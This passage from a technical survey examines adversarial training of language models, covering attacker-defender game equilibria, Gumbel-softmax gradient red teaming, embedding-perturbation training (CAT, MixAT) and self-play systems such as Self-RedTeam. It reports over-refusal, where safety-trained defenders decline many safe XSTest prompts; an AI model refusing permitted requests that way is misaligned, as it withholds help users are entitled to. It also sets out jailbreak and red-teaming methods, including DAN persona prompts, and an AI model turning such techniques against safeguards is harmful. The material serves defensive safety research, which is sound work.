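The defender still has a unique best policy against any one attacker that gives every prompt some probability. AdvGame may also have only one equilibrium, but the uniqueness of the defender's best policy does not prove it. A zero-sum game with both penalties in a single objective is easier to analyse, but AdvGame's separate rewards lack this structure. If the set of texts is finite and both reference models give every text some probability, the zero-sum objective is strictly concave in the attacker's probabilities and, when every prompt has some chance of appearing, strictly convex in the defender's. The zero-sum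 game therefore has a unique solution even when the seed is hidden.

An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows how much the hidden seed can matter. Suppose someone asks the restaurant chatbot which herbs suit a leek soup. The question might come from a benign seed about home cooking, or from a harmful seed aimed at getting the secret recipe one ingredient at a time. Let $q$ be the probability that the seed was harmful. Answering scores −1 if it was and $+b$ if it was benign, while refusing scores 0. The defender gains by answering only if

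$$(1-q)\,b\;>\;q,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q\;<\;\frac{b}{1+b}.$$

For $b=0.5$, the defender should answer only if $q$ is below 1/3. Suppose that half of all seeds are harmful, and that the attacker turns 40% of benign seeds and 10% of harmful ones into this question. Then $q=0.2$, and answering is worth 0.2 on average. If the attacker instead turns 40% of both kinds of seed into the question, $q$ rises to 0.5 and answering is worth −0.25 on average. The defender should therefore answer in the first case and refuse in the second, even though the question is worded identically.

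With a KL penalty, the defender changes its odds of answering instead of making an absolute choice. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of answering rather than refusing by these factors:

| What the defender knows | Multiplier on the odds of answering |
|---|---|
| The seed is benign | 148 |
| The seed is harmful | 0.00005 |
| Only the prompt, with $q=0.2$ | 7.4 |
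| Only the prompt, with $q=0.5$ | 0.08 |

AdvGame's formula gives the first two rows, but the trained defender has to use a single multiplier for both kinds of seed.

The same difficulty arises in *MAGIC*, where the seed's label determines whether a refusal earns or loses reward, but the theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the prompt and the reply. Subgame perfection does not determine how the defender should answer an ambiguous prompt, because the defender cannot see which seed produced it. That requires a solution concept that includes the defender's beliefs, such as perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Self-RedTeam avoids the problem by having the classifier label the rewritten prompt, so identical prompts get the same label. However, the classifier must then label the ambiguous question without seeing the seed either.

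The example also shows that the mix of seeds can determine what the defender does at equilibrium. Suppose there are no KL penalties and the attacker can either ask the ambiguous question or send the seed in plain form, which the defender always handles correctly. In a zero-sum game, the attacker never does worse by asking the ambiguous question, because the defender might mistakenly answer it when the seed is harmful or refuse it when the seed is benign. For $b=0.5$, the equilibrium defender refuses the question if more than a third of all seeds are harmful and answers it if fewer are.

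*MAGIC* and Self-RedTeam use equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds. With that mix, the defender in the example refuses. If far fewer than a third of the people asking a public chatbot the same question meant harm, the same payoffs would favour answering. A defender could therefore be at equilibrium in training and still be too cautious in use.

*Reflections and Fragments* proposes a different objective, which is to choose, among defenders that never fail on a malicious interaction, the one with the highest worst-case helpfulness on benign requests. This gives a reason to prefer a helpful defender over one that always refuses, if the helpful one can avoid every failure. In the leek soup example, no defender can both help and avoid every failure, because answering risks a failure whenever $q$ is above zero. The defender would have to refuse the question even if only one in a million people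 who asked it wanted the secret recipe.

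## Passing gradients through sampled text

Training can approach an equilibrium only through many small changes to the two models' weights. Each change depends on calculating which direction would raise or lower the classifier's score. This is usually done by backpropagation, which works backwards from the score through every step of the calculation to find how a slight change in each weight would affect the score. Backpropagation requires every step to respond smoothly to small changes, but the choice of a token does not.

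A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_i$ into probabilities, $\pi_i=e^{\ell_i}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, and a random draw then picks one token. If a logit rises slightly, the draw nearly always picks the same token, so the text and its harmfulness score stay the same and the derivative is zero. At the points where the draw switches to another token, the score jumps and has no derivative. Backpropagation therefore can't carry a useful gradient from the score through the draw to the logits.

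Policy gradients avoid differentiating through the sampling step by treating the score as a plain number and making high-scoring texts more likely. The alternative is to replace sampling with a smooth approximation. This gives the attacker more information from each text, because it gets a gradient indicating how to change every token in addition to a score for the whole prompt.

### A draw with a derivative

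The approximation starts from an exact way to draw a token, the Gumbel-max trick. Add random noise $g_i$ to each logit and pick the token with the largest total. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that $g\le t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. A computer can produce it as $-\log(-\log u)$, with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Token $i$ wins with a total of $z$ if every other total is below $z$, so its chance of winning is

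$$\int e^{\ell_i-z}\exp(-e^{\ell_i-z})\prod_{j\ne i}\exp(-e^{\ell_j-z})\,dz=\int e^{\ell_i-z}\exp\Big(-e^{-z}\sum_j e^{\ell_j}\Big)dz=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},$$

which is exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness now sits in the noise, which does not depend on the weights. The only step without a useful derivative is picking the largest total.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced that step with a second softmax, controlled by a temperature $\tau$:

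$$\tilde y_i=\frac{\exp((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau)}.$$

The result is a soft token, a set of weights that add up to 1. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, so the next model can read a soft token as a weighted average of embeddings.

Here is one draw from a vocabulary of three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
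| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| Soft token, $\tau=1$ | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Soft token, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary draw | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This draw selects token 2, although token 1 was more likely. At temperature 1, the next model receives a blend of all three tokens, and at 0.1 the blend is almost entirely token 2.

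*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that the gradient is correct on average for the score of the blends but biased for the score of real text. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ reduces the bias but makes the gradient more erratic. The derivative of a token's weight with respect to its own logit is $\tilde y_i(1-\tilde y_i)/\tau$. For token 2 above, that is 0.25 at temperature 1 but about $10^{-11}$ at temperature 0.01. If two tokens had tied, it would have been 25 at the lower temperature. At low temperatures, then, most draws contribute almost nothing and a few near-ties contribute a great deal, so a reliable average takes many draws. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training.

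They also proposed a straight-through version, which passes the real token forward and uses the soft token's derivative on the way back:

$$y_{\text{ST}}=y_{\text{hard}}+\tilde y-\mathrm{sg}(\tilde y),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells backpropagation to treat its contents as a constant. The last two terms cancel in the forward calculation, so the next model reads ordinary text. The gradient is still biased, because it describes how the score would change if the token slid slightly towards a blend, whereas a real edit swaps one token for another.

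Both versions beat the basic policy gradient on a small problem. Jang and colleagues trained a network to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, using 20 random choices among ten options each. The test loss was 59.0 with soft samples, 59.7 with the straight-through version and 73.1 with the policy gradient. A chatbot's reply can involve hundreds of choices among tens of thousands of options each.

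### Gradient-Based Red Teaming

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, had already used Gumbel-softmax to attack language models by learning a table of token probabilities. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, extended the idea to a chatbot whose replies go to a safety classifier. In the basic method there is no attacker model. The thing that learns is a table with one row for each position in the prompt and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and every row starts out uniform. Each update has four steps:

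1. Gumbel-softmax draws a soft prompt from the table.
2. The defender reads it and writes a reply, also in soft tokens, feeding each one back in before writing the next.
3. The classifier reads the prompt and the reply and gives the probability that the reply is safe.
4. Backpropagation carries the derivative of that probability through the classifier and the defender to the table, which changes so as to lower it.

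The defender and classifier, both versions of Google's LaMDA with 2 billion parameters, stay frozen throughout. At the end, the most likely token in each row goes into the finished prompt. Prompts had six learnable tokens, and replies had only four tokens during training. Wichers and colleagues ran the method 200 times from different random seeds to get 200 prompts.

Nothing in this procedure favours readable prompts, so they tried two realism terms. The first adds a cost for tokens that a pretrained language model finds unlikely:

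$$-\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_{\text{LM}}(v\mid\text{earlier tokens}),$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the table's probability for token $v$ at position $t$. The second replaces the table with a pretrained language model that learns to write the prompts, with a penalty on the squared distance of its weights from their original values. A further variant hides the prompt from the classifier, because the basic method sometimes found prompts that lowered the safety score even though the reply was harmless.

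Wichers and colleagues reproduced the reinforcement-learning attacker of Perez and colleagues for comparison. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters gave each reply an unsafe score. The success rates below are the share of 200 prompts that were distinct and drew a reply scoring above 0.9. Two of the researchers rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Source of prompts | Success, classifier reads prompt and reply | Success, classifier reads reply only | Coherence |
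|---|---|---|---|
| Table, basic method | 33% | 12% | 1.7 |
| Table with realism cost | 86% | 62% | 2.3 |
| Table, prompt hidden in training | 42% | 57% | 1.4 |
| Language model trained by gradients | 20% | 19% | 2.9 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 11% | 12% | 5.0 |
| Human-written prompts | 3% | 4% | not rated |

The best gradient variant found about eight times as many failures as reinforcement learning on the first measure, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Wichers and colleagues ran 500 to 1,000 tuning trials for each gradient method and tried about 40 settings for reinforcement learning. Counting only distinct prompts also lowers the score of an attacker that repeats itself, as the reinforcement-learning attacker often did. Doubling its prompts from 200 to 400 raised its successes only from 22 to 24.

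The fourth and fifth rows matter most for training an attacker model, since both methods adjust a language model's weights. The gradient method's lead is smaller in these rows, at 20% to 11%, or 19% to 12% when the classifier reads only the reply. The larger gains came from tables of probabilities, which can represent almost any string of tokens but yield one prompt per run. Only the reinforcement-learning prompts read like something a person might type.

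Against a defender with extra safety training, the basic method still succeeded with 18% of prompts and reinforcement learning with 1%. Wichers and colleagues then carried out by hand a single round of the process that joint training would automate. They trained the defender on 224 prompts that had drawn unsafe replies, then ran new attacks on the retrained defender. The basic method's success rate fell from 33% to 2%, and the rate of the variant with the hidden prompt fell from 42% to 11%.

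### Training an attacker and a defender this way

With an attacker model in place of the table and a defender that also learns, one chain of derivatives could serve both. Write $\theta$ for the attacker's weights, $\varphi$ for the defender's, $\tilde x$ for the soft prompt and $\tilde y$ for the soft reply. The gradients of the score $r$ are

$$\nabla_\theta r=\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial\tilde x}+\frac{\partial r}{\partial\tilde y}\,\frac{\partial\tilde y}{\partial\tilde x}\right)\frac{\partial\tilde x}{\partial\theta},\qquad \nabla_\varphi r=\frac{\partial r}{\partial\tilde y}\,\frac{\partial\tilde y}{\partial\varphi}.$$

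The attacker moves up its gradient and the defender moves down its own. The first term in the brackets is the prompt's direct effect on the classifier, which bypasses the defender. Hiding the prompt from the classifier removes that term, but also removes context the classifier may need.

The factor $\partial\tilde x/\partial\theta$ is harder to compute than it looks, because each token the attacker writes affects all the later ones. Wichers and colleagues did not backpropagate through the decoding steps, so the attacker's updates ignored this influence. That may be tolerable for a six-token prompt, but an attacker that sets up a fictional scene in one sentence and exploits it three sentences later would get no credit for the set-up.

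No published system appears to train an attacker and a defender language model together through this relaxation. Self-RedTeam, *MAGIC* and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* all train on scores or comparisons of finished texts. The nearest precedent is *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), in which a text generator learns through Gumbel-softmax samples to fool a classifier, while a second copy of the classifier learns from the generated examples. That defender outputs a label, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through a written reply. *EGG* (2019), a toolkit for studying how networks develop a shared code, supports training a cooperating sender and receiver together through soft messages. It also offers a hybrid that trains the receiver with backpropagation and the sender with a policy gradient.

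Text-generating adversarial networks faced the same obstacle, since the discriminator's gradient has to reach the generator through discrete words. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, used the relaxation to pass this gradient. However, real text consists of exact tokens and generated text of blends, so the discriminator can tell them apart without considering their content. The generator can respond only by sharpening its output, which moves it into the range where gradients are erratic. By contrast, no opponent compares an attacker's prompts with real text, so unless the temperature is low or the tokens are straight-through, the attacker can succeed with blends that no user could type.

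The best evidence that the method can train a modern language model comes from a single-player task. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, scored by a fixed reward model. On held-out prompts, the average reward was 0.76 for the straight-through version, 0.62 for the basic policy gradient and 0.51 for PPO, a widely used refinement of the policy gradient. The gradients also varied less with the straight-through version, with a spread of 0.003 compared with 0.050 for the basic policy gradient.

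These rewards probably overstate the straight-through version's advantage. All methods used the same learning rate, and after 250 updates the basic policy gradient had barely moved the model from its reference, while the straight-through version had moved it far. The final scores also came from the reward model used in training. With soft tokens and no straight-through step, the reward was only 0.59 and some gradients became enormous. But the temperature fell only from 2.0 to about 1.8 during the run, so this version trained throughout on tokens that were far from discrete.

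Nel's experiment had conditions that are hard to meet with two players, including replies of at most 64 tokens. Backpropagation through generation needs the intermediate results of every decoding step, and with an attacker, a defender and a classifier in the chain, it needs the results from all three at once. Recomputing some of them saves memory but takes time. Policy gradient training can discard these results and recompute the probabilities of the finished text in one pass. Soft tokens also use memory, because a 1,000-token reply over a vocabulary of 100,000 involves 100 million weights. Nel kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each position, and the straight-through runs still took about twice as long as the basic policy gradient runs.

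The models must also share a vocabulary. If entry 4,012 is a different word in the defender's vocabulary than in the attacker's, the defender will apply the attacker's weight of 0.55 on that entry to the wrong word. Nel's experiment used Qwen3 as both generator and reward model, and Wichers and colleagues used LaMDA as both defender and classifier, but many guard models come from a different family than the defender they judge. The developer also needs the weights of every model in the chain, which rules out a judge available only through a company's interface. A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict would add another long text to differentiate through, and the faithfulness check would need a derivative as well.

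Blends are also normally new to both the defender and the classifier, so a classifier that is accurate on ordinary text may still give meaningless scores to a mixture of "salt" and "sugar". Models can learn to use blends, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains models to reason in soft tokens. Straight-through tokens avoid the problem by using ordinary tokens in the forward pass, but the backward pass then uses the derivative of the blend, which doesn't match.

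### Perturbing the defender's input directly

Gradients have had more success in defender training when the attack does not have to be text. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a small perturbation $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request $x$. They choose it to make a particular harmful reply $\hat y$ more likely, by repeating the step

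$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\pi_D(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

ten times, where $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings and $\alpha$ the step size. No $\delta_i$ may grow beyond 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. The defender then learns to give a refusal more probability and $\hat y$ less, with the perturbation still in place. In the main version, called CAT, it also trains on ordinary conversations to stay useful.

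This is the image method of Mądry and colleagues applied to embeddings. It needs no attacker model because it uses the defender's own gradient to compute each request's perturbation from scratch. The harmful replies come from a fixed dataset, so training requires no sampled tokens and no classifier. However, the method produces no attack prompts for the developer to read, and the defender is trained only against the replies in the dataset.

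The main attraction is that training takes less compute. R2D2, the training method that accompanied HarmBench, searches for real strings of tokens to append to each request. One update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT on the same kind of processor. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much compute as CAT over a whole training run.

This training helped against real prompts, even though perturbed embeddings correspond to no real text. Fine-tuning one model without the perturbations gave no added protection, which suggests the perturbations caused the improvement. A small Phi-3 model trained with a variant that learns from preferences between replies resisted all three main types of text attack on 40 test requests. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses this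 kind of training in a much simplified model with linear attention.

Later tests found larger gaps. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) ran several attacks on each of 40 HarmBench requests. Against a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained with CAT, at least one attack succeeded on about two-thirds of the requests. A thorough paraphrase lies far outside the region covered by small perturbations of the original wording.

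Their remedy is to paraphrase the harmful requests before perturbing them. For half of the training batches, another language model rewrites the requests using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the gradient steps start from the embeddings of the rewritten requests. For the other half, the steps start from the plain requests. The first four numerical columns below give the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, and the last two give compliance with the safe prompts in XSTest.

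| Model | Undefended | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT | Compliance, undefended | Compliance, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% | 98.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% | 99.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 47.2% |

Neither ingredient helps much alone by this strict measure. Alternating between them without perturbing the paraphrases left failure rates of 22.5% for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama 3, so perturbing the paraphrases seems to help. The cost was about $11 for Zephyr, compared with an estimated $192 for R2D2. Appended strings remained the main weakness. Training on some of them as well cut Zephyr's failure rate to 7.5% but raised the cost to about $80.

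With 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and results also vary between runs of the same attack. Three runs of one attack, in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompt, succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests against the same CAT-trained Zephyr. MixAT's results varied less. In a test on 240 requests that left out the appended-string attack, MixAT failed on 6.7% and CAT on 56.2%, so the small sample does not explain the difference between them.

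An ablation in *MixAT* is evidence for joint training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks against the original model, instead of against the defender as it changed, the failure rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

The training that provides this protection also causes over-refusal. Three of the four models in the table refused more than half of XSTest's safe prompts after training, although they still answered at least 85% of a simpler set of harmless requests. Compliance also varied widely with the random seed. Three Zephyr training runs that differed only in seed all ended with a failure rate of 12.5%, but their compliance rates were 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%.

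## Reinforcement learning for both players, with shared or separate weights

Training on perturbed embeddings doesn't use an attacker model, so it doesn't produce one. Systems in which two language models write to each other mostly use policy gradients. These don't require the harmfulness score to be differentiable with respect to the attacker's tokens, so developers can choose the models much more freely.

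### One policy gradient for each player

Let $\theta$ be the attacker's weights, $\varphi$ the defender's, and $R_A$ and $R_D$ their rewards. Leaving out the KL penalties, the attacker's average reward is a sum over every possible exchange,

$$J_A=\sum_{s,x,y}p(s)\,\pi_\theta(x\mid s)\,\pi_\varphi(y\mid x)\,R_A(s,x,y),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of drawing seed $s$. Only the factor $\pi_\theta(x\mid s)$ depends on the attacker's weights. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, differentiating the sum gives another average over exchanges, and the same step works for the defender:

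$$\nabla_\theta J_A=\mathbb{E}\big[R_A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s)\big],\qquad \nabla_\varphi J_D=\mathbb{E}\big[R_D\,\nabla_\varphi\log\pi_\varphi(y\mid x)\big].$$

To estimate the attacker's gradient, the developer samples exchanges, records the classifier's scores, and differentiates the attacker's log-probabilities. The defender affects this estimate only through the replies that the classifier scores. Unlike the differentiable relaxation, this method therefore allows the models to have different vocabularies and doesn't require the defender's or classifier's weights.

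The drawback is that a single reward gives little information about which part of the prompt worked. The log-probability of a prompt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the same reward multiplies every term. If one phrase in a 50-token prompt caused the defender to give a harmful response, the filler around it gets just as much credit, and only averaging over many samples separates the two. But an opening sentence that sets up a later trick also gets credit, which it would not in the gradient method of Wichers and colleagues.

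Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimate less noisy. The average gradient stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled text, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that several of these systems use, draws a group of texts for the same input and scores each against the others:

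$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If four rewrites of the soup request score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that seed. An attacker that starts out too weak can therefore stay weak.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

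Self-RedTeam, the system of Liu and colleagues, uses a single set of weights for both players. An instruction at the start of the input tells the model which role to play. One exchange runs as follows:

1. The model receives the attacker's instruction and a seed. It reasons in a hidden passage, then writes a disguised version of the seed. Half of the seeds skip this step and go to the defender in plain form.
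2. The model receives the defender's instruction and the finished prompt, without the attacker's reasoning. It reasons in a hidden passage of its own, then replies.
3. WildGuard, the classifier, reads the prompt and the reply but neither hidden passage. It returns three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Each role receives its reward, and one update to the shared weights combines the gradients from both.

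The table gives the reward when each condition holds. When it does not, the sign is reversed.

| Condition | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is harmful | $+h$ | $-h$ |
| The defender refuses a benign prompt or answers a harmful one | $+k$ | $-k$ |
| The player's own output has the required format | $+f$ | $+f$ |
| The rewritten prompt has the same label as the seed | $+v$ | none |

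The faithfulness check in the last row is loose. It compares only the labels "harmful" and "benign", so an attacker could swap one harmful request for another and still pass. It also reduces the attacker's reward whenever a disguise fools WildGuard as well as the defender, so the defender gets less practice on the best-hidden requests.

The optimiser is REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method that needs no second network to predict rewards. For the token at position $t$ in a text by player $P$, the advantage is

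$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})},$$

so each token pays for drift from the reference model from that point on. The method then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, separately for each role. Liu and colleagues found this separation critical when one model has to learn from opposite rewards.

A simplified case suggests why. Suppose the defender wins nine exchanges in ten, and each role gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the roles shared one mean and standard deviation, these would be 0 and 1, so a failed attack would get an advantage of −1 and a successful one +1. With a separate mean and standard deviation for each role, a failed attack gets −0.33 and a successful one +3. Training then pushes the model much less strongly away from ordinary failed prompts and much more strongly toward the rare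 prompt that works.

Liu and colleagues also mix in supervised training on 30,000 of the model's own earlier answers to preserve its conversational quality. A run lasts 200 steps and takes two to four hours on four H200 processors.

The results below compare each model before and after training. The attack success rates are based on one reply per prompt. WildGuardTest is the test set that accompanies the classifier, and the last Llama model is a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

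| Starting model | Attack success, WildGuardTest (disguised) | Attack success, WildJailbreak (disguised) | Compliance, WildJailbreak (disguised benign) | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.5% → 24.5% | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.3% → 17.9% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.9% → 8.0% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
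| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% → 9.4% | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 47.8% → 13.8% | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

Harmful replies fell for every model, with little loss of compliance in all but one. The Llama model without refusals had to learn safety from scratch and ended up refusing about a fifth of the disguised benign prompts.

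The gains also appear under judges other than WildGuard, so they are not just a product of its quirks. PAIR is an attack in which a language model keeps revising its prompt, and its success rate against the 7B model fell from 30.5% to 18.5% according to HarmBench's own classifier. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns and tries ten plans for each harmful behaviour, fell less, from 88% to 80% with GPT-4o as judge.

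### Whether shared weights weaken the attacker

La Malfa and colleagues argue that a model cannot attack itself properly. Let $r$ be the defender's reward and $-r$ the attacker's. When both roles use the weights $\theta$, the combined update is

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{defence}}-\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s)}_{\text{attack}}\big)\Big].$$

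If an attack fails, $r$ is positive, so the defence term makes the safe reply more likely and the attack term makes the prompt less likely. If an attack succeeds, $r$ is negative, so the attack term makes the prompt more likely and the defence term makes the harmful reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues expect these updates to the same weights to conflict. In their account, the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle instead of finding stronger ones, and both roles end up at a mediocre compromise. They call this self-consistency.

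Some of this would happen with separate weights too, since any attacker trained by policy gradient learns to drop prompts that fail, which leads it to search for better ones. With shared weights, the defence term can also change how the model attacks, and the attack term can change how it defends. But the attack term concerns the probability of a prompt that comes after the attacker's instruction, while the defence term concerns the probability of a reply that comes after the defender's. In a large network, training may be able to change one probability with hardly any effect on the other.

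Self-RedTeam credits each role only for its own tokens, as if the opponent were fixed. The combined update therefore differs from the gradient of the players' total reward, which is zero because the rewards in a zero-sum game always sum to zero. With shared weights, the full gradient of the defender's reward would include a term for the prompt as well as one for the reply, and the attacker's full gradient would cancel it exactly, leaving the weights unchanged.

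A first-order expansion shows what to look for. Let $g_A$ and $g_D$ be the gradients from each role's own tokens, so that $g=g_A+g_D$, and let $\bar J_A$ be the attacker's average reward against a frozen copy of the defender. A small step of size $\eta$ that trains only the defender gives

$$\bar J_A(\theta+\eta g_D)=\bar J_A(\theta)+\eta\,g_A\cdot g_D+O(\eta^2).$$

If the dot product of the two players' gradients is negative, training the defender makes the model worse at attacking, and if it is positive, better. This interpretation requires freezing the opponent when computing each gradient. La Malfa and colleagues instead write the expansion with each player's whole objective. In a zero-sum game with shared weights, those gradients are exact opposites, so the product can never be positive. But that only means an attacker gets less reward against a better defender, which is also true of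 two separate models.

The expansion therefore shows that interference is possible, but not whether it helps or hurts, how large it is, or what effect it has over hundreds of steps. *Reflections and Fragments*, a later paper by La Malfa's group and two of Self-RedTeam's creators, states that if the players share no trainable weights, neither update can alter the other player's weights, and a small enough step always improves the defender against the current attacker. The paper notes that this does not imply convergence, safety or robustness.

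The paper also reports that the two players' gradients conflict when one model learns both roles. Separate adapters avoid this conflict unless both players' updates are projected back onto the base model, which freezing that model prevents. The conflict alone does not show how much weaker the attacker becomes.

Self-RedTeam provides a more tangible sign of interference. In a sample of rewrites from Liu and colleagues' Llama 3.1 attacker, 25% were refusals, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen attackers. They attribute this to Llama's safety training carrying over into the attacker's role through the shared weights. Yet *MAGIC* reports that an unmodified Llama 3.1 also often refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so some of this tendency to refuse predates joint training. Training can still trigger refusals. One Llama attacker began refusing at step 200, while another with the same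 sampling seed showed no refusals at that point.

### Separate adapters on a frozen base

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, the remedy that La Malfa and colleagues propose, keeps one copy of the base model and never changes it. Each player gets its own low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W'=W+BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, $A$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $m$ is small. With $d=4{,}096$ and $m=16$, the adapter has about 131,000 weights in place of the matrix's 16.8 million. Switching roles means switching adapters. The seeds, the rewards, the classifier and the type of optimiser all follow Self-RedTeam.

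To compare the attackers, La Malfa and colleagues had each one rewrite 100 harmful requests, then sent the rewrites to the untrained base model. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply gave substantive harmful help. In the second row of results below, each method's attacker faces the other method's defender.

| Target | Separate adapters attack, 3B | Self-RedTeam attacks, 3B | Separate adapters attack, 7B | Self-RedTeam attacks, 7B |
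|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35% | 18% | 24% | 9% |
| The other method's defender | 17% | 6% | 18% | 6% |

Against the base model, the gaps of 17 and 15 points are nearly three times their standard errors, so the choice of 100 requests probably does not explain them. The separate adapters produced stronger attackers at these two sizes, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing weights, because Self-RedTeam also retrains the whole model. Training a single adapter in both roles would show how much of the gap is due to sharing. The separate adapters also produced longer attacks, averaging 233 tokens at 3B and 251 at 7B, compared with 59 and 90 for Self-RedTeam.

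La Malfa and colleagues interpret the second row as showing that the shared-weight defender is markedly more permissive, but most of that difference comes from the attackers. At 7B, the adapter attacker's success rate was a quarter lower against the Self-RedTeam defender than against the base model. The Self-RedTeam attacker's success rate was a third lower against the adapter defender than against the base model, but that is a drop of only three prompts, from nine successes to six. At 3B, the success rates fell by about a half for the adapter attacker and two-thirds for the Self-RedTeam attacker.

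Standard safety tests are a better way to judge the defenders. The figures are attack success rates on disguised harmful prompts. DAN is a collection of prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona.

| Model | Defender | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Original | 28.2% | 94.9% | 24.1% | 67.7% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 23.4% | 88.5% | 15.6% | 60.3% |
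| | Separate adapters | 12.2% | 72.1% | 8.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 27.9% | 89.7% | 23.4% | 61.3% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 17.8% | 72.6% | 15.6% | 42.3% |
| | Separate adapters | 16.9% | 75.6% | 15.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 14.6% | 84.5% | 11.9% | 64.7% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 11.6% | 66.1% | 5.6% | 46.7% |
| | Separate adapters | 13.1% | 70.6% | 9.3% | 44.6% |

The adapters do clearly better than Self-RedTeam at 3B and about equally well at 7B. At 14B, Self-RedTeam does better on five of the seven safety measures, including three of those in the table. This suggests that sharing weights doesn't inevitably leave both roles in a poor compromise. A larger network may have more room to keep the roles apart, or full retraining may be more powerful than a small adapter when the model is large.

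Self-RedTeam also does much worse in these tests than in Liu and colleagues' own, where they report that training cut the 3B model's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 87% to 54%. Here the rate fell only from 95% to 89%. The two evaluations may have handled the model's hidden reasoning differently. The adapters' large lead at 3B is partly due to this unusually weak Self-RedTeam result.

Freezing the base model also helps preserve its existing abilities. On five reasoning and mathematics tests, the 3B Self-RedTeam model's average accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapter version scored 73.8%. However, some adapter runs began producing repetitive nonsense.

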